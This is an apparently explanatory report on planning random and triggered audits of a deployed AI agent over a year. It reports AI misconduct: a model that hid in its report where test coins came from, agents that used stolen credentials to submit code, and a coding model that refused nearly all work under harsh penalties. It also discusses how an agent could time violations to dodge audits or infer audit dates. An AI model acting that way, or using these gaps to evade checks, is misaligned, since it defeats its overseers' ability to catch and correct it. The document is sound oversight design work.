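Across all stations with checks, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% during the campaign and the 90 days after it. In the paper's abstract, these figures are for the rotating checks alone, but in the results section they are the average for both strategies. At stations with rotating checks, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the evidence on deaths is weaker. Fixed checks had no significant effect on either. The difference between the strategies was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

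Drunk drivers had probably learned to avoid the roads with fixed checkpoints. Police caught fewer of them there as the weeks went by, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints hardly changed. If drivers had simply stopped drinking, accidents around the fixed checkpoints should have fallen too.

Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of this learning to the data. They estimate that drivers at first expected a crackdown to last about three days and thought police were less than half as likely to check the third-best road as the best one. In the model, drivers who met police on the best road also avoided the second-best, because they expected checks there. They tried the third-best road, found no police and kept using it.

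The researchers then used the model to simulate campaigns with 20 checks per station. The best unannounced campaign spread the checks over 100 days and put 60% of them on the second and third roads. It cut drunk driving by 67%. Announcing that the campaign had begun, without saying where the checks would be, raised the reduction to 72%. If drivers already had accurate beliefs about police strategy, the best unannounced campaign instead lasted 20 days, put 90% of checks on the main road and cut drunk driving by 97%. Even then, the police had to check the other roads occasionally so that drivers wouldn't switch to them.

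These are simulations that rely on a very imprecise estimate of how much drivers wanted to avoid the police. The experiment itself is stronger evidence, and it supports rotating checkpoints when offenders can go elsewhere. An AI operator that always audits payments and never email has the equivalent of a fixed checkpoint. An agent that can read its colleagues' messages could learn this pattern much faster than the drivers did.

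### Concentrating audits in secret

An operator can also concentrate its audits without announcing them. Avenhaus and Kilgour, as summarised by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, study a game in which one inspector has two parties to inspect. The inspector should put all the effort into one party, chosen at random, if the chance of detection rises faster than the effort spent, and divide the effort between them if it rises more slowly.

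The same calculation applies to the months of a deployment. The operator in the running example can spend 83 hours on each of the 12 months, or 333 hours on each of three months chosen secretly at random. Take the earlier example of a data leak in forty harmless-looking steps, all within one month. An 83-hour audit might have a 10% chance of piecing the steps together, and a 333-hour audit a 60% chance. Auditing three random months then has a 0.25 × 60% = 15% chance of catching the leak, compared with 10% for auditing every month.

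For a violation that is easier to recognise, the two chances might be 40% and 80%. Auditing every month then catches it 40% of the time, while auditing three random months catches it only 20%. The operator can estimate these chances by planting known violations in the records and giving auditors different amounts of time to find them.

Concentrating audits in secret avoids the main weakness of an announced crackdown, because the agent doesn't know which months the auditors will choose and so can't move the leak to a safe one.

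### Can audits deter an AI?

All the thresholds above assume that violators lose something when auditors catch them, but it is unclear what, if anything, an AI loses.

Penalties may work through training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model writes code, another audits it, and both receive rewards or penalties that depend on the outcome. The paper borrows from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. But Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Such penalties require no foresight from the model, but they affect a deployed agent only if someone uses the audit findings to train it further.

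An agent is deterred in the ordinary sense only if it knows about the audits, expects a finding to have bad consequences for it, and acts differently as a result. The small test of Fable 5.2 did not show that the model feared any consequence.

A model with a lasting aim would lose opportunities to pursue it if it were restricted or withdrawn, and retraining might remove the aim altogether. But a model has little to lose from early withdrawal if it expects its developer to replace it within months, or if it has already achieved its aim.

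For these reasons *b* could be close to zero, and a 10% budget would then deter violations only in periods the operator is certain to audit. It is safer to plan audits around what they can find and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

An operator can measure how well audits deter minor violations. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that police can measure deterrence during a crackdown by comparing the crime rates of two similar groups that face different risks of being caught. The operator could randomly split the agent's sessions into two halves, tell the agent in one half that it audits 20% of those sessions and in the other half that it audits 2%, and then audit at those rates. An automated filter would count skipped checks in both groups. With 5,000 sessions in each group, if the agent skipped checks in 3% of sessions at the lower audit rate and 2% at the higher rate, the difference would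 be too large to attribute to chance.

A session cannot change its group, but a scheming model might leave a serious violation to a session in the group with fewer audits, or recognise the notices as an experiment. A positive result would therefore show that notices discourage shortcuts, but not that they would prevent serious violations by a scheming model.

### Why heavier penalties can mean fewer audits

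Raising the penalty may not substitute for auditing more often. In the inspection game that Agarwal and colleagues use, a higher penalty doesn't reduce violations if the auditor is free to choose how often to audit.

Let *g* be what the model gains from misbehaving, and *D* the difference between its reward for good work and its penalty for misbehaviour that the auditor catches. The auditor gains *C* from a catch, loses *F* from a false alarm and pays *A* for each audit. At the equilibrium,

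audit probability = *g*/*D*

violation rate = (*A* + *F*)/(*C* + *F*)

If *g* is 1 and *D* is 5, the threshold is again 20%. If *C* is 10, *F* is 2 and *A* is 1, the model misbehaves 25% of the time. Doubling *D* to 10 halves the audit probability to 10% but leaves the misbehavior rate at 25%. Raising *C*, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 10 to 18 lowers the misbehavior rate to 15%.

A heavier penalty makes the model behave better at first. The auditor then finds fewer violations and audits less, until the model again gains as much from misbehaving as from behaving well. Violations settle at the rate that makes an audit only just worth the auditor's effort, and the penalty doesn't affect that rate.

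Kolokoltsov and colleagues trace this result in criminal justice to the political scientist George Tsebelis. In their own version of the game, heavier fines do reduce violations, because the inspector keeps the money and so has more reason to inspect. If an inspection costs 1 and catches 80% of violations, and an undetected crime is worth 1, raising the fine from 4 to 9 cuts the violation rate from 25% to 12.5%.

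An operator can avoid the problem by committing to an audit rate in advance. A heavier penalty then lowers the rate needed for deterrence without lowering the actual rate, which may deter a violator that cares about the penalty. The operator also has to keep its auditors careful when they rarely find anything. Planting cases of known misconduct and crediting auditors who spot them would help.

Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training because they found that the model and auditor do not settle at the equilibrium on their own. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this cut programming hallucinations by up to 52% compared with the best alternative they tried. When they trained the coding model without an auditor, it declined nearly every problem. An operator that penalises every error harshly could likewise end up with an agent that avoids mistakes by refusing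 work.

### What to publish and what to hide

The operator should publish the audit rule, the probabilities and the consequences of a finding, because audits can't deter an agent that doesn't know about them. The operator might state in the agent's instructions that it chooses audit weeks at random, that each week has at least a 10% chance of being chosen, that auditors read all records since the previous audit, and that it will withdraw an agent that conceals a violation.

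The actual audit dates should stay private, much as the Belgian police hid the radar's position. The air-monitoring evidence suggests that the agent's human colleagues shouldn't know the dates either.

Published probabilities help an agent that can choose where to misbehave. If the operator announces a 16% chance of an audit for payments and 4% for email, an agent that could steal money through either will use email, where the theft has only a 4% chance of being audited. An operator that wants to audit some work more heavily can publish a minimum audit probability for all work and keep the higher probabilities secret.

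The announcements also have to be true. Banerjee and colleagues raise the possibility of police publicising crackdowns and never carrying them out, but people would come to expect this. An agent that can search the company's records might discover a false announcement sooner than the public would.

### Annual audits required by law

When a law requires annual audits, as Illinois's SB 315 does, companies know roughly when the next one is due. That matters little for look-back audits based on records that the company could not alter. But if auditors check only what is in place on the day they arrive, a company can neglect its safeguards for months and restore them just before the audit.

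Auditors can also keep their choice of records unpredictable by making it after the year ends. The company could deposit its logs with an outside party during the year, and the auditors could then draw 13 of the 52 weeks at random. Each week would have a 25% chance of being examined, and nobody could know in advance which weeks would be chosen. If the auditors caught every violation in the weeks they examined, this would deter a violator with a *b* above 3.

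But annual audits are slow, since six months pass on average between an ordinary fault and the next audit. Legal audits may also concern a developer's safety practices rather than a particular agent's actions. An operator should not count them as part of its own random floor.

Fixing the frequency of audits by law has the advantage of stopping auditors from skipping a year because the last few were clean. In the inspection game, heavier penalties lead to fewer audits, and a fixed frequency prevents this. But auditors can still do less work in each audit unless the rules also set a minimum number of records to examine.

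## Putting together and running a one-year plan

The operator in the running example should settle most of its plan before the agent starts work, when nobody has results to defend yet. It has to list the possible harms, divide the hours among them and choose how to draw the audit dates. During the year it carries out the audits, records the results and revises the plan.

### Listing the harms by speed

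The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, plans its inspections around how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into bomb parts. Its safeguards glossary estimates this time for each material, from days for plutonium metal to months for low-enriched uranium or plutonium in spent fuel. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors need to visit.

These estimates assume that the state already has the factories, has tested the process with dummy parts and has built the rest of the weapon. The IAEA also traces the possible routes to a bomb without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. An AI operator can likewise assume that the agent has already written the script and found the password, and ask only what the agent could do next.

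For an office agent, the list might begin like this. The times are invented.

| Harm | Time until it is permanent | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database that has no backup | Minutes | A person's approval beforehand |
| Sending out a customer list in small pieces | 10 days | Flags that people read the same day |
| Paying false invoices | 6 weeks | Frequent look-back audits |
| Skipping identity checks | Months | Random reviews all year |

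Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each risk a score and recording whether it is rising and when someone last assessed it. They then break the risk into the steps that lead to harm and look for a control at each step. For the customer list, the steps might be opening the database, copying records and sending them out. At each step, the operator can ask whether the log would record it and whether anyone would check the log.

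### What each part of the budget would find

Suppose the operator allots 200 hours to January, the first month, 400 to a minimum level of random review throughout the year, 250 to triggered review and 150 to a reserve. In January, reviewers use the 200 hours to check 800 actions drawn at random from that month.

The table shows the chance that each part finds at least one bad action. It assumes that bad actions are spread evenly over the year, that the filter marks 80% of them and 1% of honest actions, and that reviewers recognise a bad action when they read it.

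| Part of the budget | Hours | Reviews | 1 bad action | 100 bad actions | 1,000 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 200 | 800 | 0.08% | 8% | 55% |
| Random floor | 400 | 1,600 | 0.16% | 15% | 80% |
| Triggered review | 250 | 1,000 | 8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Reserve | 150 | None planned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All parts together | 1,000 | 3,400 | 8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

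A quarter of the hours produces nearly all of the detection, but only because the filter marks the misconduct. The next table compares the mixture with using all 4,000 reviews in one way. The last three columns show the results when the filter marks none of the bad actions.

| Schedule | 1 bad action, filter works | 100, filter works | 1,000, filter works | 100, filter fails | 1,000, filter fails | 1,000 from April on, filter fails |
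|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 21% | 91% | 80% |
| All in January to March | 0.4% | 33% | 98% | 33% | 98% | 0% |
| All random | 0.4% | 33% | 98% | 33% | 98% | 98% |
| All triggered | 32% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mixture isn't clearly the best in any column. Triggered review alone is four times as likely to catch a single bad action, and random review alone does better whenever the filter fails. The mixture suits an operator that can't predict which of these cases it will face.

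The January hours help auditors find problems sooner, but they look like poor value in these tables, which don't measure that benefit. If a careless fault affects one action in 400 from the first day, random reviews have a 90% chance of finding a case by the end of January with these hours, compared with 28% with the floor alone.

An unused reserve doesn't help find problems, so if no incident has drawn on it by the end of September, the operator can use it for 600 more random reviews in the last three months. That raises the share of actions reviewed at random in those months from 0.16% to 0.4%, the same as if the operator had used its whole budget for random reviews.

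### How the division should change

**Irreversible harm.** Suppose the agent takes 600 actions a year that could immediately do permanent damage, such as deleting a database or making a very large payment. Checking each one for 15 minutes before it takes effect requires 150 hours. This is approval rather than auditing, but it uses the same people. If the hours come from the random floor, the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 violations that the filter misses falls from 91% to 84%. In return, a person checks all 600 of the most dangerous actions. With 6,000 such actions, approval would take 1,500 hours, and the operator would have to remove some of the agent's permissions instead.

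If tests with planted cases show that the filter recognises only a few kinds of misconduct, the operator could move 200 of the 250 triggered hours to the random floor. The chance of finding at least one of 100 violations that the filter misses would rise from 21% to 27%, and for 1,000 violations it would rise from 91% to 96%. However, the chance of reviewing a single violation of a kind the filter does recognise would fall from 8% to 2%.

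A low detection rate alone isn't enough reason for the operator to make this change. A filter that marks 5% of every kind of bad action and 1% of honest ones still makes a bad action five times as likely as an honest one to be in the review queue.

A model that can see audits may notice that they are frequent in the first month and wait until it ends to misbehave. If 1,000 later violations get past the filter, moving 120 hours from January to the floor raises the chance of finding at least one of them from 80% to 88%. But the move also lowers, from 90% to 71%, the chance that random reviews find the careless fault by the end of January. The operator should keep some of the reserve for December too, in case the model has been counting audits and expects the hours to have run out.

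| Situation | First month | Random floor | Triggered review | Approval beforehand | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 200 | 400 | 250 | 0 | 150 |
| 600 irreversible actions a year | 200 | 250 | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| Filter misses most kinds of misconduct | 200 | 600 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Model can see audits | 80 | 520 | 250 | 0 | 150 |

These adjustments are reasonable, but calculating the best ones would require the operator to know how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do.

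### Drawing the dates and keeping them private

The random floor's 400 hours come to about 1.1 hours a day over the year, enough for four or five reviews a day. If an auditor did these reviews daily, there would be no audit dates to keep secret, but larger audits on fewer dates make it easier to see how separate actions fit together.

To choose those dates, the operator can hold a lottery every working morning with an 8% chance of an audit. Over 250 working days this gives 20 audits on average, and usually between 12 and 28. Each audit covers all actions since the last one, with 1.1 hours allotted for each day in between. A typical audit comes after 18 days and takes 20 hours to review 80 actions. One more audit just after the year ends covers the remaining actions.

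This rule keeps the total at 400 hours however many audit dates are drawn. Even an agent that sees every audit still faces the same odds of an audit the next working morning. The drawback is an uneven workload. After a gap of 60 days, the next audit takes 66 hours, so the operator needs a second auditor who can help at short notice.

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should choose the audit dates at random. If that person draws lots each morning and phones the lead auditor when the draw selects that day, there is no list of future dates for anyone to find. An operator that has to plan staffing can have all the dates drawn in January, but then only the lead auditor and the person who drew them should have the list.

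The agent's human colleagues should hear about an audit as late as possible. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, the auditors prepare without telling the people responsible for the work. They give notice only when they need a meeting, and hold it soon afterwards, so that nobody has time to learn what they hadn't understood. An auditor of an AI agent can likewise read the logs first and then question the agent's colleagues.

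Nuclear inspectors considered visiting sites on random dates partly to save money. *Short Notice Random Inspections* describes how the IAEA's duties grew while its budget for them did not rise in real terms. The agency was investigating surprise inspections at reactors in Canada and a fuel factory in the United States.

A surprise inspection of a nuclear plant is more useful if the plant has already put on record what it did. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes plants that send the IAEA a daily declaration through a secure electronic mailbox. An AI operator could have its agent file a short statement each evening of the payments it made, the accounts it used and the data it sent out. The agent wouldn't know which statements the auditors would later compare with the logs. The model that spent someone else's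 test coins in June left their origin out of its final report, and a direct question about which accounts it had used might have revealed this sooner.

### Four ways to time an outside review

An operator may also want outsiders to review its agent or its own auditing. Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing such reviews at AI developers.

*Ad hoc* reviews happen when the developer and the evaluator agree that one would be useful. The three-week review of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 was one. Such reviews are easy to arrange because neither side commits to another, which makes them good for trying new methods and building trust. But long gaps can follow, each new review may need a new agreement, and a developer may be keener to invite reviewers when it expects a good result.

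*Periodic* reviews follow a fixed schedule, such as every three months, so nobody has to decide each time whether a review is needed. Evaluators can check whether the developer fixed earlier problems and compare results over time. However, the reviews may not happen when risk is greatest, and developers can use the time before a review to select documents or influence what staff do.

*Event-based* reviews follow a trigger that the developer and evaluators agreed on in advance, such as a more capable model, new permissions for agents or the failure of a safeguard. They direct scarce evaluators to the times when risk has changed, and the size of the review can match the event. But the triggers are hard to define precisely, evaluators depend on the developer to report them, and some, such as a serious incident, come after the harm.

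*Unannounced* reviews are random spot checks within an agreed period. They are more likely to show normal conditions, and the possibility of a visit encourages good practice all year. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and British food businesses use them. But a developer may need time to vet visitors and supervise their access, and might have to interrupt a large training run. Surprise also adds little where the developer couldn't easily change what evaluators will see, even with notice.

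Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be present continuously because developers' systems change quickly. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest periodic reviews, plus extra reviews after important events.

An operator that audits its own agent's logs avoids most of the drawbacks of surprise audits, since its auditors already have access and needn't interrupt anything. Unannounced audits can therefore play a larger part in its plan than Charnock and colleagues give them at AI developers. Periodic reviews by outsiders are still useful for checking that the internal audits took place. The operator can't easily fake those audits if the outsiders hold the lottery results.

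### Carrying out and recording the audits

At each random audit, the auditor draws actions from the stored copy of the log and reads each one together with the instruction behind it and the events around it. The auditor shouldn't replace a dull action with a more interesting one. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors drop a case during preparation if the evidence looks reassuring, unless the case was drawn at random.

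The auditor spends about an hour each working day on triggered review, enough to read four flags. The filter produces about 27 flags a day, so most will go unread. To catch harms that take only days, the auditor should choose from the newest flags, because a flag from last month may concern a customer list that has already left the company.

The operator should record every audit, including those that found no problems, with the date it was drawn, the date it took place, the hours spent, the actions reviewed and the result. Without the hours and dates, nobody can later tell a careful audit from a hurried one. Bodkin and colleagues recommend keeping audit material in tamper-proof storage. The agent also shouldn't be able to read it.

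A finding should lead to a specific task. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example in which auditors find that a company deleted important conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditors' report rates the risk, describes the consequences, recommends keeping records of flagged sessions longer, and names a person who must make the change by a certain date.

### What an investigation can cost

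The independent review of the Hugging Face attack shows why the plan needs a reserve. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July. They started with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. The full set of the agents' messages to each other arrived late on the final day, and the investigators reported that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

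OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August. By then they had about 285 transcripts. They traced a sample of messages to the agents that had written them and found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. It then collected a fuller set, and the investigators returned for another two days. Most of the analysis in the final report comes from the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had on that third visit.

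Three people working eight hours a day for six days would spend 144 hours, almost the entire reserve in the example. They would have spent 48 hours over the original two days. Neither figure includes the days they spent writing and revising their reports elsewhere.

The investigators also had far more transcripts than they could read, an amount Semafor compares to about 10,000 novels. They used AI agents for most of the analysis, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. If an auditor costs $100 an hour, that is four times the cost of all 1,000 of the operator's auditing hours.

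The AI agents made the investigation possible in the time available, but one left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit code to Hugging Face.

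The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of it lying, but couldn't rule this out. An operator that needs AI to read its logs should therefore consider using a different model from the one under investigation, and should have people read a random sample of what that model labels harmless.

Few operators will face an incident with hundreds of cooperating agents, and one case isn't enough to estimate how much work a typical investigation takes. But other investigations could grow the way this one did. The first selection of records covered only part of the incident, and the investigators discovered this only because they looked for what was missing. A reserve of 150 hours is enough for one investigation that grows from 50 hours to 150, or three that stay at 50.

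### After a finding

When auditors find a violation, the operator should restrict the agent's access in that area and preserve the records before working out the cause. It should then estimate how many similar violations there are. Auditors review one action in 625 under the floor, so one bad action found this way suggests about 625 in the year. This estimate is very rough, but it justifies searching the logs for more.

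The investigation also needs a stopping rule. Charnock and colleagues point out that a fixed time limit makes a review easy to plan but can end it before the evaluators understand the problem. A review without a limit can continue long after it stops being useful. They suggest ending a review when it has answered a set of agreed questions or reached a maximum length. The operator in the example could allow 50 hours for each finding and require written approval for more.

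Once someone has fixed the problem, the auditors should check the fix themselves. Under Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, restrictions stay in place until the auditors have checked it, and repeated failures lead to heavier restrictions. An operator might let an agent keep its permissions after one careless payment, remove them after a second, and take the agent out of service at once if it tried to hide what it had done.

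Investigating one incident should not stop the random audits. Otherwise, an agent could easily create a period when it is safer to misbehave by causing a small incident. If the reserve runs out, the operator should first take hours from triggered review of minor risks.

### After a long run of clean audits

Suppose that by the end of June, the floor's random reviews have covered about 800 of half a million actions and found no bad ones. By the rule of three, the half million could still include nearly 1,900 bad actions.

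Before relying on the clean record, the operator should check that its auditors would have noticed a problem. It can plant 20 known violations among the records they review. If the auditors catch only 10, they need more training.

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors can apply lighter measures at some facilities once the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that longer detection times may then be acceptable. But the IAEA reaches that conclusion only after evaluating all the relevant information it has about the state, including any signs of undeclared activity. Clean audits of an agent's actions give the operator much less evidence about what the agent might do in other circumstances.

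If auditors find no careless errors of a particular kind for six months, an operator can spend fewer hours on that kind, for example by reading fewer flags about invoice formatting. But it should keep the lottery's odds and the random floor unchanged until the end of the year.

### Revising the plan and running short of hours

Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI developers write an annual audit plan and revise it at set times, such as every quarter. Revising a plan takes little staff time because it mainly occupies the chief auditor, while an extra audit occupies a whole team. They also give an example of how fast a risk can change. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

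At each quarterly review, the operator should update its list of harms, compare the auditing hours spent with the hours planned, and decide whether a new model or permission calls for another short period of heavy auditing. It should write down the reason for any reduction in random audits, and someone who isn't responsible for the agent's output should approve the reduction.

Suppose only 60 hours remain for random audits on October 1, although the plan needs about 100 for the last three months. If the auditors continue at the usual rate, they will run out in late November and leave more than five weeks uncovered. The operator should instead keep the same odds of an audit and make each audit smaller, so that even an agent that learns about the shortage has no period when it is safe from audits. With 60 hours, the random audits have a 21% chance of finding at least one of 250 bad actions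 in those months, compared with 33% with the full 100.

A better solution is to find more hours or give the agent less to do. If neither is possible, the year-end report should state that the last quarter received less scrutiny. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar convention among professional auditors, who normally aim for "reasonable assurance" but can give "limited assurance" when they have done less work or seen less evidence.

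### Signs that the plan is failing

**Someone can guess the dates.** The operator can test for this by giving an employee outside the audit team the same access to emails, calendars and files as the agent has. The employee names 50 working days on which an audit seems likely, and must make each guess before the day arrives and without help from the auditors. If each working day has an 8% chance of an audit, about four guesses will be right by luck. Ten or more correct guesses would happen by luck less than 1% of the time, so the operator should then look for the leak.

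**Audits are late or missing.** A busy department may repeatedly ask the auditors to come back next month, and each request can sound reasonable. Bodkin and colleagues have a useful rule that if the people responsible don't attend a meeting within the allowed time, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess" and the work stays on hold until the meeting takes place. An AI operator could suspend the agent's riskier permissions whenever an audit is more than a week late, which would give the department a reason to cooperate.

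**Audits still happen but get shorter.** If the average review falls from 15 minutes to seven, the auditors may be getting faster or skimming. Planted cases can show whether they are skimming.

**The agent may behave differently when auditors are busy.** The plan's clearest test of this is to compare January with February and March. The filter should produce about 830 flags a month, and chance alone will rarely make the average for February and March more than about 9% higher than January's. A larger rise could mean that the agent was waiting, or only that its work changed. A smaller rise proves little because most flags are false alarms, so even a hundred extra violations over the two months would add only about 5% to the number of flags. The operator should also compare the violations that people confirmed, although there may be too few to show a pattern.

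Random reviews find violations that the filter missed. A single miss could be bad luck, but several of the same kind mean that the filter can't recognise that kind of violation. The operator should then move hours from triggered review to random review until a new version of the filter passes a test.

If auditors report the same fault in March, June and September, more auditing won't help. The operator already knows about the problem and has to fix it or stop giving the agent that kind of work.
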